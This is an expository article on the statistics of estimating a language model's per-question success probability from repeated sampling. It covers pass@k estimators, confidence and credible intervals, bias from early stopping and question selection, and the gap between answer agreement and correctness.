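# Estimating a language model's per-question accuracy from repeated samples

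## What repeated sampling estimates

Repeated sampling estimates the probability that a language model answers a particular question correctly. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times and uses the fraction of answers that match the reference answer as the estimate. Repetition is useful because the model's answers are partly random. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the software draws the next token from a probability distribution that the model has computed. Two runs on the same question can differ at an early token and end in different answers.

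Suppose a question asks for the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The correct answer is 8. An evaluator asks a model this question eight times, each in a fresh conversation, and gets 8, 8, 23, 8, 8, 13, 8 and 8. Six of the eight answers are correct.

The *protocol* is everything the evaluator held fixed while sampling: the model version, the prompt, the temperature (a setting for how random the token draws are), the available tools and the reasoning effort (roughly how much text the model may work through before it answers). The *reference answer*, also called the key or gold answer, is the answer recorded as correct. The *grader* decides whether an answer matches the reference, and may be a simple rule, a program, a second model or a person. The *success probability*, written p, is the chance that one answer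 sampled under this protocol is correct. The evaluator can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from the *match rate*, the fraction of the n sampled answers that the grader accepts. Here the match rate is 6/8, or 0.75.

Eight sampled answers give only a rough estimate of p, the model's accuracy on the question. The model would get exactly six of the eight right about 21% of the time if p were 0.6, and about 15% of the time if p were 0.9.

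It is hard to measure a person's probability of answering a question correctly by asking it repeatedly, because the person remembers earlier attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that language models are unusual in this respect because an experimenter can draw a fresh answer as often as the budget allows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as a fixed part plus a random part that averages to zero. When the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the fixed part is p, the model's probability of answering that question correctly.

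### The success probability belongs to a model and a protocol

p depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and temperature is the clearest example. Before drawing each token, the software divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) estimated p at 16 to 38 temperatures for four open models on coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically using 1,500 answers per question at each temperature.

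At temperature 0, without outside sources of randomness, the model gives the same answer every time, so p is either 0 or 1. In practice some variation can remain, and ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among its sources. Orly and colleagues found that when the answer at temperature 0 was right, p typically falls steadily as the temperature rises. When it was wrong, p rises to a single peak and then falls. For some questions that peak is high and very close to temperature 0, so a question with p = 0 at temperature 0 can be easy at a slightly higher temperature.

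Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove noise because it can change the expected score. Miller describes a true/false test on which a model's success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, for an expected score of 2/3. At temperature 0, the model always correctly answers the questions whose success probability was above 1/2 and always gets the others wrong. Three quarters of the questions were above 1/2, so the same model's expected score rises to 3/4.

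In measurements on real models, raising the temperature lowered accuracy for some models and raised it for others. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tests models on mechanical engineering tasks, the accuracy of the small model ministral-3 fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% as the temperature rose towards 1. The accuracy of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and that of gpt-oss:20b with reasoning switched on improved. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the accuracy of a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight rose from 60.6% at temperature 0 to 65.0% at 0.6. Part of the reason may be that the compressed model got stuck in repetitive loops in 28.8% of its answers at temperature 0, against 18.0% at 0.6.

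Accuracy also depends on the prompt, more for some models than for others. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, put the same questions to ten small models under several versions of the prompt. On SST-2, a test of judging whether a film review is favourable, the gap between the best and worst of four versions was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 points for Mistral-7B. For a stronger model on a simple format, the effect can be too small to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, in which average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. With so few questions, that range was not statistically significant.

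Tools can affect a model's score more than either. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. On research-level mathematics, tools raised the score of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only from 91.33% to 93.88%. Reasoning effort also affects scores. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 scores from 58 to 66 on its index across the model's five effort settings.

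These figures are averages over many questions, but an expected average can change only if p changed on some of them. A value of p is incomplete without its protocol, and evaluators do not always control the whole protocol. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) set the temperature to 0 wherever possible, but could not for GPT-5, which does not let users choose it. Epoch AI found that one hosting service never received the reasoning-effort setting that the testers had sent through an intermediary, so three nominally different protocols were the same.

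### Five quantities from the same answers

The match rate is easy to confuse with several other numbers that come out of the same samples. Two more invented questions help to separate them. A brick weighs one kilogram plus half a brick: how many kilograms does it weigh? (2.) In how many ways can five people sit at a round table, if rotations count as the same seating? (24.)

| Question | Reference | Eight sampled answers | Match rate | Agreement | Modal answer correct? | pass@2 |
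|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 8 | 8, 8, 23, 8, 8, 13, 8, 8 | 6/8 | 6/8 | yes | 27/28 |
| Brick | 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 2/8 | 5/8 | no | 13/28 |
| Round table | 24 | 24, 120, 24, 12, 120, 24, 60, 12 | 3/8 | 3/8 | yes | 18/28 |

The *answer frequency* is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and the *modal answer* is the answer with the highest frequency. *Agreement* is the modal answer's frequency, so it can be computed without a reference answer. If only one answer counts as correct, agreement is never lower than the match rate, and the two are equal exactly when no wrong answer is more common than the correct one. On the brick question, agreement is higher than the match rate because the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

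Real models can show a gap of about the same size. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and accuracy for OLMo 2 7B. On questions about academic material from its training data, agreement averaged 87% and accuracy 76%. On news questions from after the model's release, agreement was still 74%, while accuracy was 34%. The second gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only news questions that three OLMo models consistently got wrong in open-ended form. The result still shows that a model can answer consistently on material it does not know.

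*Majority voting* returns the most common answer, which is either right or wrong for each question. On the round-table question, the model is right only three times in eight, but voting returns the right answer because the wrong answers are scattered and none is as common as the right one. On the brick question, a single sample has a one-in-four chance of being right, but voting returns a wrong answer.

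The quantity *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Eight answers form 28 different pairs, and for the brick question 13 of those pairs contain a correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 13/28. Pass@k rises with k whenever p is above zero, so it can be high even when p is low. It is useful for a user who can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program against tests. A user who needs every attempt to succeed should look instead at the chance that all k attempts are correct. One of the tests run by Artificial Analysis reports this for five attempts, as pass^5.

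The last quantity is accuracy averaged over a benchmark. The average over k attempts is called *mean@k*, though many leaderboards label it pass@1. Over the three questions, mean@8 is 11/24, or about 46%, and no single question has that match rate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, but that a given model solves two thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The 52.6% average is therefore far from the chance of success on most individual tasks.

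### Two assumptions

Reading 6/8 as an estimate of p depends on two assumptions. One is that the samples are independent, meaning that once the question and protocol are fixed, no answer influences another and no two share any randomness. If a server stores its first reply and returns it seven more times, the evaluator has eight copies of one draw, and the match rate can only be 0 or 1. This failure is easy to overlook because the match rate would still equal p on average over many such experiments, but the seven copies add no information. Asking all eight times in one conversation is worse because the later answers come from a different prompt.

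This *dependence given the question* differs from *correlation across questions*, in which successes cluster because some questions are easier for the model than others. In the table, one correct answer on remainders suggests that another answer on remainders will also be correct, because p is high there. This correlation arises even when the sampling is sound, but it means, as Miller warns, that an analyst should not treat the 24 answers as 24 independent observations when calculating the uncertainty of the benchmark average.

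The other assumption is that a match with the reference means the answer is correct. If the reference is wrong, the match rate estimates how often the model gives the same wrong answer. The grader can also make errors when the reference is right. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models multiple-choice science questions and scored the first character of each response. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, because responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". Scoring the same responses with a different grader raised average measured accuracy by 61 to 67 percentage points. More sampling doesn't correct this kind of error, because it only makes the estimate of the match rate more precise.

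### Uses, calibration and the Brier score

Repeated sampling is most often used to reduce random variation in reported benchmark scores. The number of attempts per question varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies one to five on the tests in its main index, with a default temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for models with it. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual on GPQA-Diamond, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) advises at least ten on small benchmarks.

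Match rates also measure how difficult a question is for a particular model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) takes 32 responses per question and sorts questions by how often a base model answers them correctly, to see where extra reasoning helps. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated p for pairs of questions in which the harder one builds on the easier. They then computed how likely a model is to solve the easy question given that it solved the hard one. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 92.2%. A single run could not have shown whether a model that failed the easy question lacked the skill or made an occasional mistake. Orly and colleagues convert p into a difficulty score, the number of attempts needed for about a 63% chance of at least one success. A question with p = 0.25 scores about 3.5, and one with p = 0.01 scores about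 99.5.

A third use is training models to report how likely they are to be right. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, sample several answers to a question from a fixed model and grade them against a reference answer. They then train a confidence estimate, made before the model answers, to predict the fraction of answers that match the reference. The reference answer is needed only during training.

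*Calibration* and the *Brier score* are the standard measures for judging such confidence. A model is calibrated if its answers with confidence c are correct a fraction c of the time. If it attaches confidence 0.75 to 40 answers, it is calibrated at that level if 30 are correct and overconfident if only 20 are. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. For the eight answers to the remainder question, a constant confidence of 0.75 gives (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 for each of the six correct answers and 0.75² = 0.5625 for each of the two wrong ones, an average of 0.1875. A constant confidence of 0.95 gives an average of 0.2275.

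Two confidence estimates can both be perfectly calibrated and still have different Brier scores. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have p = 1 and half have p = 0.5. A model that reports 0.75 on every question is perfectly calibrated, since three quarters of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. Reporting each question's own p is also calibrated and lowers the expected score to 0.125.

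## Guarantees for independent samples

When sampled answers are independent and the grader makes no mistakes, the number of correct answers in n samples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. That distribution determines how much the match rate is likely to differ from p, and therefore how many samples an evaluator needs for a given precision.

### Bias and variance of the match rate

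Each sampled answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a single score has expected value 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The match rate, written p̂, is the average of n such scores, so its expected value is also p. This makes p̂ an *unbiased* estimator of p. If an evaluator repeated the experiment many times, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee on its own, because it holds for every n, including n = 1, where the estimate is always 0 or 1.

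The *variance* of the match rate, its expected squared distance from p, measures how large the errors are. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the expected square of one score is p, and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, which gives np(1 − p) for the sum of n scores. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this variance, the *standard error*, is the typical size of the error. For p = 0.75 and n = 8, it is about 0.15. For a given n, it is largest at p = 0.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

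Only the variance calculation relies on independence. If a server returns one stored reply eight times, the variance of the estimated accuracy is p(1 − p), eight times the variance for eight independent answers.

### How many samples are enough

By the law of large numbers, the match rate converges to p as n grows. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error of ε or more by the variance divided by ε². Here that bound is p(1 − p)/(nε²), which shrinks towards 0 as n increases. The bound also shows that 500 samples are enough for an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, though fewer would suffice.

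Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives a much smaller number:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error. For any s > 0, the match rate p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when exp(sn(p̂ − p)) is at least exp(snε). The probability of this is at most the expected value of the first exponential divided by the second. The samples are independent, so the expected value is a product of n factors, one per answer. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because scores lie between 0 and 1. The resulting bound, exp(ns²/8 − snε), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front.

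Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 184.4, so 185 samples are enough for any value of p.

An evaluator who wants a reliable estimate for every question on a 500-question benchmark needs more samples. With a 5% failure probability on each question, the expected number of estimates that miss by 0.1 or more could be as high as 25. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one estimate misses is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, even if errors on different questions are related. Allowing each question a failure probability of 0.05/500 = 0.0001 keeps that sum at 5%, and the formula then requires 496 samples per question.

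| Error below | Samples for one question | Samples per question for 500 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 496 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,981 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 49,518 |

Covering 500 questions instead of one takes less than three times as many samples per question, because the sample size depends on δ only through a logarithm. Greater precision requires far more samples, because the sample size grows with 1/ε².

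The first row for 500 questions still comes to 248,000 answers. The benchmark average is much cheaper to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent scores with different success probabilities, so a single answer to each of the 500 questions puts the average score within 0.1 of the average p with a probability above 99.99%. (This is the average for those 500 questions; a claim about other questions would have to allow for variance across questions.)

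These sample sizes are cautious because p is unknown, so they have to work for every value of p. Even at p = 0.5, the worst case, an estimate from 185 samples has less than a 1% chance of being off by 0.1 or more, and a normal approximation suggests that about 97 samples would meet the guarantee. If p were known to be close to 0 or 1, even fewer would be enough.

### Intervals for small samples

With eight samples, the useful thing to report is a range of plausible values for p. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, produces a range containing the true p 95% of the time. The textbook version relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores has an approximately normal distribution. It takes the match rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors:

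p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 6 correct out of 8, the textbook interval runs from 0.45 to 1.05, even though no probability exceeds 1. The formula estimates the standard error by substituting p̂ for the unknown p, so when the model gets 0 or 8 correct out of 8, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval has no width. A model with p = 0.9 gets all 8 correct 43% of the time, and the interval is then the single point 1, which excludes 0.9. The interval's actual coverage for p = 0.9 and n = 8 is about 56%.

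The *Wilson interval* avoids the substitution. For each candidate value of p, it asks whether the observed match rate lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that this candidate would produce, and it keeps the candidates that pass. The condition |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) is quadratic in p, and with z = 1.96 its solution is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 correct answers out of 8, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.93, so eight samples can't distinguish a model that fails the question more often than not from one that almost always answers it correctly.

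If none of the eight answers is correct, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 0.31, the value at which the chance of eight failures, (1 − p)⁸, falls to 5%. So a question the model failed eight times may be one it solves almost a third of the time. Ruling out p above 0.01 at the same confidence takes 299 failures in a row.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about p before sampling, and updates it with the results. Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of getting c correct answers in n samples is proportional to p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), so by Bayes' rule the updated distribution, the *posterior*, is proportional to the same expression. This is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. Its mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is the fraction correct after adding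 one correct and one incorrect answer to the sample.

For 6 correct answers out of 8, the posterior is Beta(7, 3), with mean 0.70. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% *credible interval* of 0.40 to 0.93. Given the prior, p lies in this range with probability 95%. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. The posterior mean is biased, since it equals 0.9 after eight samples when p = 1, but it has the smallest possible expected squared error if the prior is right.

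| Method | 0 of 8 correct | 6 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0 to 0 | 0.45 to 1.05 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.32 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.003 to 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.93 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval in the table uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage for every p, but it is wider. The Beta interval for 0 out of 8 excludes p = 0, the value that fits the data best, because it cuts off 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. An interval that keeps the values with the highest posterior density would start at 0.

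Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even at size 100, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also fell short. If all eight scores are 1, every resample is all 1s, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the textbook one does. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. In the paper, each data point is a question on a benchmark, but the calculation is the same for repeated answers to one question.

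The Bayesian interval did well partly because the simulation drew the success probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. In simulations with other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook interval. These coverage figures are averages over many values of p, and coverage at a particular value can be worse. If p is 0.02, a Wilson interval from eight samples contains it only 85% of the time, because a single success moves the lower limit just above 0.02. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider but guarantee the stated coverage at every p, so they are the better choice for someone who needs that guarantee.

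### Ranking models with posteriors

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply the Beta posterior to whole benchmarks. They compute a posterior for each question and average the posterior means to score the model. To allow more than two grades of answer, they replace the Beta distribution with its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution.

With a uniform prior and right-or-wrong grading, a model's posterior mean accuracy is (Na + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of answers per question and a is the model's average accuracy. This score rises with a, so it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, provided that N is the same for every model. When N differs, the rankings can differ too. For example, one correct answer out of one has a higher raw accuracy than nine out of ten, but a lower posterior mean (0.67 versus 0.83).

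The Bayesian method also gives a closed-form standard deviation for each score. Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between two models' scores by the combined standard deviation and treat the models as tied if the result is below 1.645. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true average accuracies of 0.608 and 0.6213. The method ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time after 80 answers per question. Reaching about 95% required 199 answers per question, or almost 6,000 per model. When the researchers ranked 20 real models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, 80 answers per question separated them into only 11 ranks.

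They also compared ranking models by average accuracy with ranking them by pass@k, using 11 models and four sets of contest problems. For each method, they counted how many answers per question it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 answers and stay the same from then on. On HMMT 2025, this took about 44 answers with average accuracy and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, it took about 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average accuracy did not settle within 80 answers.

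This comparison favours average accuracy, because the reference ranking is the ranking by average accuracy over 80 answers. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, so the two can rank models differently however many samples there are. A model with p = 0.5 on every question has an average accuracy of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model with p = 1 on 60% of the questions and p = 0 on the rest scores 60% on both. The experiment does show that pass@k is a poor substitute when the goal is to measure average accuracy.

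A prior can also include information, such as results from an older version of the model. In a simulation of eight models and their updated versions, using the old results improved the ranking when there were few new answers. When the prior contained 16 old answers per question, it began to hurt the ranking as new answers accumulated, because the old results still pulled the estimates towards the previous version.

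### Estimating pass@k

For a single question, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, because k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample k answers and record whether any is correct. This is unbiased but very noisy, since each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that is now standard. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. They sampled n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

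1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) groups of k answers, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong answers, so the formula gives the fraction of groups with at least one correct answer.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the pass@k estimator is unbiased. Any k of the n samples, chosen without looking at the results, are k independent samples, so they include a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator is the fraction of all such groups of k that include a correct answer. Its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether the averaged quantities are independent.

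On the brick question, where two of eight answers were correct, the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is 1 − C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Putting the match rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a lower estimate, 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. This plug-in formula amounts to drawing four answers from the eight *with* replacement. It can therefore pick the same wrong sample twice, which can't happen when the model generates four fresh samples.

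The plug-in estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p for k ≥ 2. Underestimating p therefore raises the estimated chance that all k answers are wrong by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For k = 2, the bias is exactly −p(1 − p)/n, the negative of the match rate's variance. For k = 4, n = 8 and p = 0.25, the true pass@4 is 0.68 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.61. The unbiased estimator gives 0 when none of the eight answers is correct, 0.5 when one is and 0.79 when two are, and it averages 0.68 over all possible outcomes.

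Chen and colleagues found that some of the plug-in bias remained even when n was more than five times k. Because the bias shrinks as n grows, a model can appear to improve only because it was sampled more often. For the chance that all k attempts succeed, the plug-in estimate is instead too high on average. Hariri and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for this chance, C(c, k)/C(n, k). With six correct answers out of eight and k = 5, it gives 0.11, while the plug-in estimate, 0.75⁵, is 0.24.

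No estimator of pass@k can be unbiased with fewer than k samples. The probability of any particular sequence of n right and wrong answers is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the expected value of anything computed from those answers is a polynomial of degree at most n, but pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Walder and Karkhanis derive the result this way from a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, and also show that for large n the estimator's variance is approximately k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n.

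Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy when k is large compared with n. One of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues display has p = 0.005 for Codex, and so a pass@100 of 39%. With 200 samples, there is a 37% chance that none passes, which would make the estimate 0. Averaging over 164 problems removes much of this noise, but pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100, but putting 28.8% into 1 − (1 − p)^100 would give almost 100%.

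The formula also requires n to be the number of independent answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes evaluations that set n to the number of test cases run on a single submitted program. The test results all come from one answer, so they give no information about what a second attempt would produce.

### Stopping at the first success

The match rate is unbiased when the evaluator fixes the number of samples, n, in advance. If the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop sampling, the match rate can be biased even though every answer is independent.

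Suppose p = 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first correct answer, with at most two tries. Half the time the first answer is correct and the raw fraction is 1. A quarter of the time the first is wrong and the second correct, so the fraction is 1/2. Otherwise both are wrong and the fraction is 0. The average is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, which is higher than p because a wrong first answer leads to a second try that can raise the fraction, while a correct first answer ends the run. The bias is worse with no limit on the number of tries. At p = 0.1, the raw fraction then averages about 0.26.

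Yang and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their study of easy and hard question pairs. For the smaller open models, they sampled 20 answers per question. For commercial models and those with around 70 billion parameters, they sampled three answers and stopped if any was correct. Otherwise they continued until the first correct answer or the twentieth attempt. They estimated p by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable, and derived that this value is the number of correct answers divided by the number sampled.

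That derivation is right, but a maximum-likelihood estimate need not be unbiased. The fraction correct among the first three answers averages p. When all three are wrong, that fraction is 0 and further sampling can only raise it, so the bias is always upwards. For p = 0.9 it is negligible, but for p = 0.5 the estimate averages about 0.53, and for p = 0.2 it averages about 0.28, which is 40% too high. GPT-4 Turbo averaged between 74% and 96% on the study's question sets, so the effect on its scores was probably small. Llama2-70B-Chat's score on the hard coding questions, which averaged about 21%, was more susceptible to this bias.

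Yang and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy in return for fewer paid queries, and argued that their rule puts samples where they help most. This argument has some merit. At p = 0.2, the root-mean-square error is about 0.23 with three fixed samples and 0.19 with their rule, which uses 5.5 samples on average. Six fixed samples would give an unbiased estimate with an error of 0.16, but would double the cost of every question that the model finds easy.

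An evaluator who stops early can remove the bias by changing the estimator. Suppose the evaluator samples until the second correct answer, with no limit on the number of attempts. If that answer arrives on attempt T, then 1/(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p.

### Selecting questions by their match rate

Choosing questions according to their results can introduce bias even when n is fixed and every match rate is computed correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model has p = 0.8 on all of them. The chance that eight out of eight answers are correct is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, so about 168 questions get a perfect score by luck. If an evaluator selects these as the questions the model has mastered, their recorded match rate is 100%, but their success probability is still 0.8. Eight new answers to each would average about 80% correct, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

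The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Of 1,000 questions with p = 0.2, about 168 have no correct answer in eight attempts. A researcher who collects these seemingly unsolvable questions, changes the prompt or trains the model further, and tests them again will see accuracy rise from 0% to about 20% even if the change did nothing.

Picking the best of several protocols has a similar effect. If ten prompts all give p = 0.5 on a question and the evaluator tries each one eight times, the highest of the ten match rates averages about 0.76.

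Selecting with one set of samples and estimating with another avoids this bias. The new samples were not used in the selection, so their match rate is an unbiased estimate of p for the questions or prompts that remain. A Bayesian posterior can also correct for selection if its prior matches the actual distribution of success probabilities. If those probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, questions with eight correct answers out of eight would average 0.9 on a new sample, which is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. In the example where every question has p = 0.8, that posterior mean is too high.

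## Theory of agreement without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, an evaluator can't compute a match rate but can count how often the model gives each answer. Evaluators commonly use an answer's frequency as the probability that it is correct. In the remainder example, six of eight samples gave 8, so 8 gets a confidence of 0.75. On the brick question, five of eight samples gave 1.5, so 1.5, which is wrong, gets a confidence of 0.625.

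*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this substitute to train models. Its method, test-time calibration learning, samples 32 responses to each question and trains the model to report, as its confidence in an answer, the fraction of those responses that give that answer. The paper's mathematical justification for the substitute relies on an assumption.

### The step from frequency to correctness

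Zhang and colleagues argue in Proposition 4.2 that an answer's frequency can be used in place of the probability that it is correct. The proof starts with a fixed question and one candidate answer, a. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives a in a single sample. The frequency of a among n independent samples is an unbiased estimate of q(a) and converges to it as n grows, by the same argument as for the match rate and p.

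The proof is sound up to this point, but it has not yet used the correct answer. The last step is that if the model's answer distribution reflects its uncertainty about which answer is correct, then answers with a larger q(a) are more likely to be correct, so q(a) is a proxy for the probability of correctness. Nothing earlier in the proof supports the assumption about the model's uncertainty. Even if it holds, it only implies that q(a) puts answers in the right order. For example, answers with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6 would be in the right order if they were correct 30% and 20% of the time, but those frequencies would be very poor estimates of the probabilities of correctness.

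Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct answer the other 10%. With more samples, the frequency of the wrong answer converges to 0.9, even though its probability of being correct is 0, so extra sampling doesn't remove the error. The frequency of the correct answer converges to 0.1. Using these frequencies as confidence gives a Brier score of 0.81 whichever answer the model produces, compared with 0.25 for always using a confidence of 0.5.

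Highly consistent wrong answers are common in some settings. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that 60% of the incorrect answers on four sets of financial questions had a consistency of at least 0.8.

The assumption makes more sense as a claim about calibration across many questions, where about 90% of all answers with frequency 0.9 are correct. It can't hold for a single question, because once the question and the reference are fixed, an answer is either right or wrong, so its probability of being correct is 1 or 0. For example, a model might give one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time on each of ten questions. If the common answer is correct on nine of them and the rare answer on the tenth, the frequencies are perfectly calibrated. The tenth question is the counterexample above, so even a perfectly calibrated model will give the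 same wrong answer 90% of the time on some questions.

### A bound that depends on the unknown error

Theorem 4.1 of *TTCL* bounds the difference between the loss for training on frequencies and the loss for training on correctness. Let c be the confidence the model reports for a response, s the frequency of the response's answer, and z the probability that the answer is correct. Training on frequencies minimises the average of (c − s)², whereas the ideal would be to minimise the average of (c − z)². If ε is the average of |s − z|, the two losses differ by at most 2ε, whatever confidences the model reports.

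The proof is short. Factoring the difference of two squares gives

(c − s)² − (c − z)² = (z − s)(2c − s − z)

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the last factor lies between −2 and 2. The difference for any one response is therefore at most 2|s − z|, and averaging over responses gives a bound of 2ε.

This bound holds for any model, but how much it guarantees depends on ε. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the bound adds no information once ε reaches 0.5. In the counterexample, s is 0.9 for an answer with z = 0 and 0.1 for an answer with z = 1. The distance between s and z is 0.9 in both cases, so the bound is 1.8. A model that learned to report its answer frequencies perfectly would have an error of 0 on the training objective and 0.81 on the ideal one.

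If a model chooses between only two answers to a question, ε on that question equals its error rate, 1 − p. The bound is then useful mainly where the model is almost always right, such as at p = 0.98, where the bound is 0.04. With more possible answers, ε is large when the model often gives the same wrong answer and small when its errors are spread out. If the model never finds the correct answer but gives ten wrong ones equally often, each has a frequency of 0.1, so ε is only 0.1. In that case, the low frequencies correctly indicate that its accuracy is low.

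Computing ε requires reference answers, so without them it's impossible to tell whether the bound is tight or too loose to be useful. The evidence that frequencies work as training targets has to come from experiments, such as those in which Zhang and colleagues cut calibration error by an average of 71% on eight benchmarks.

### The limit of agreement

The proposition in *TTCL* concerns an answer fixed before sampling. Agreement is measured on the most common answer, which is chosen after seeing the samples, and this introduces a bias. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out what agreement estimates. They study models that answer questions about charts redrawn in different styles, but their mathematics requires only independent draws from a single answer distribution, so it also applies to repeated samples.

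If the model has a single most likely answer, with probability π, then as n grows, agreement converges to π and the modal answer in the sample settles on that answer. This probability depends only on how the model distributes its answers, so replacing every entry in the answer key would change the accuracy figures but not the agreement figures.

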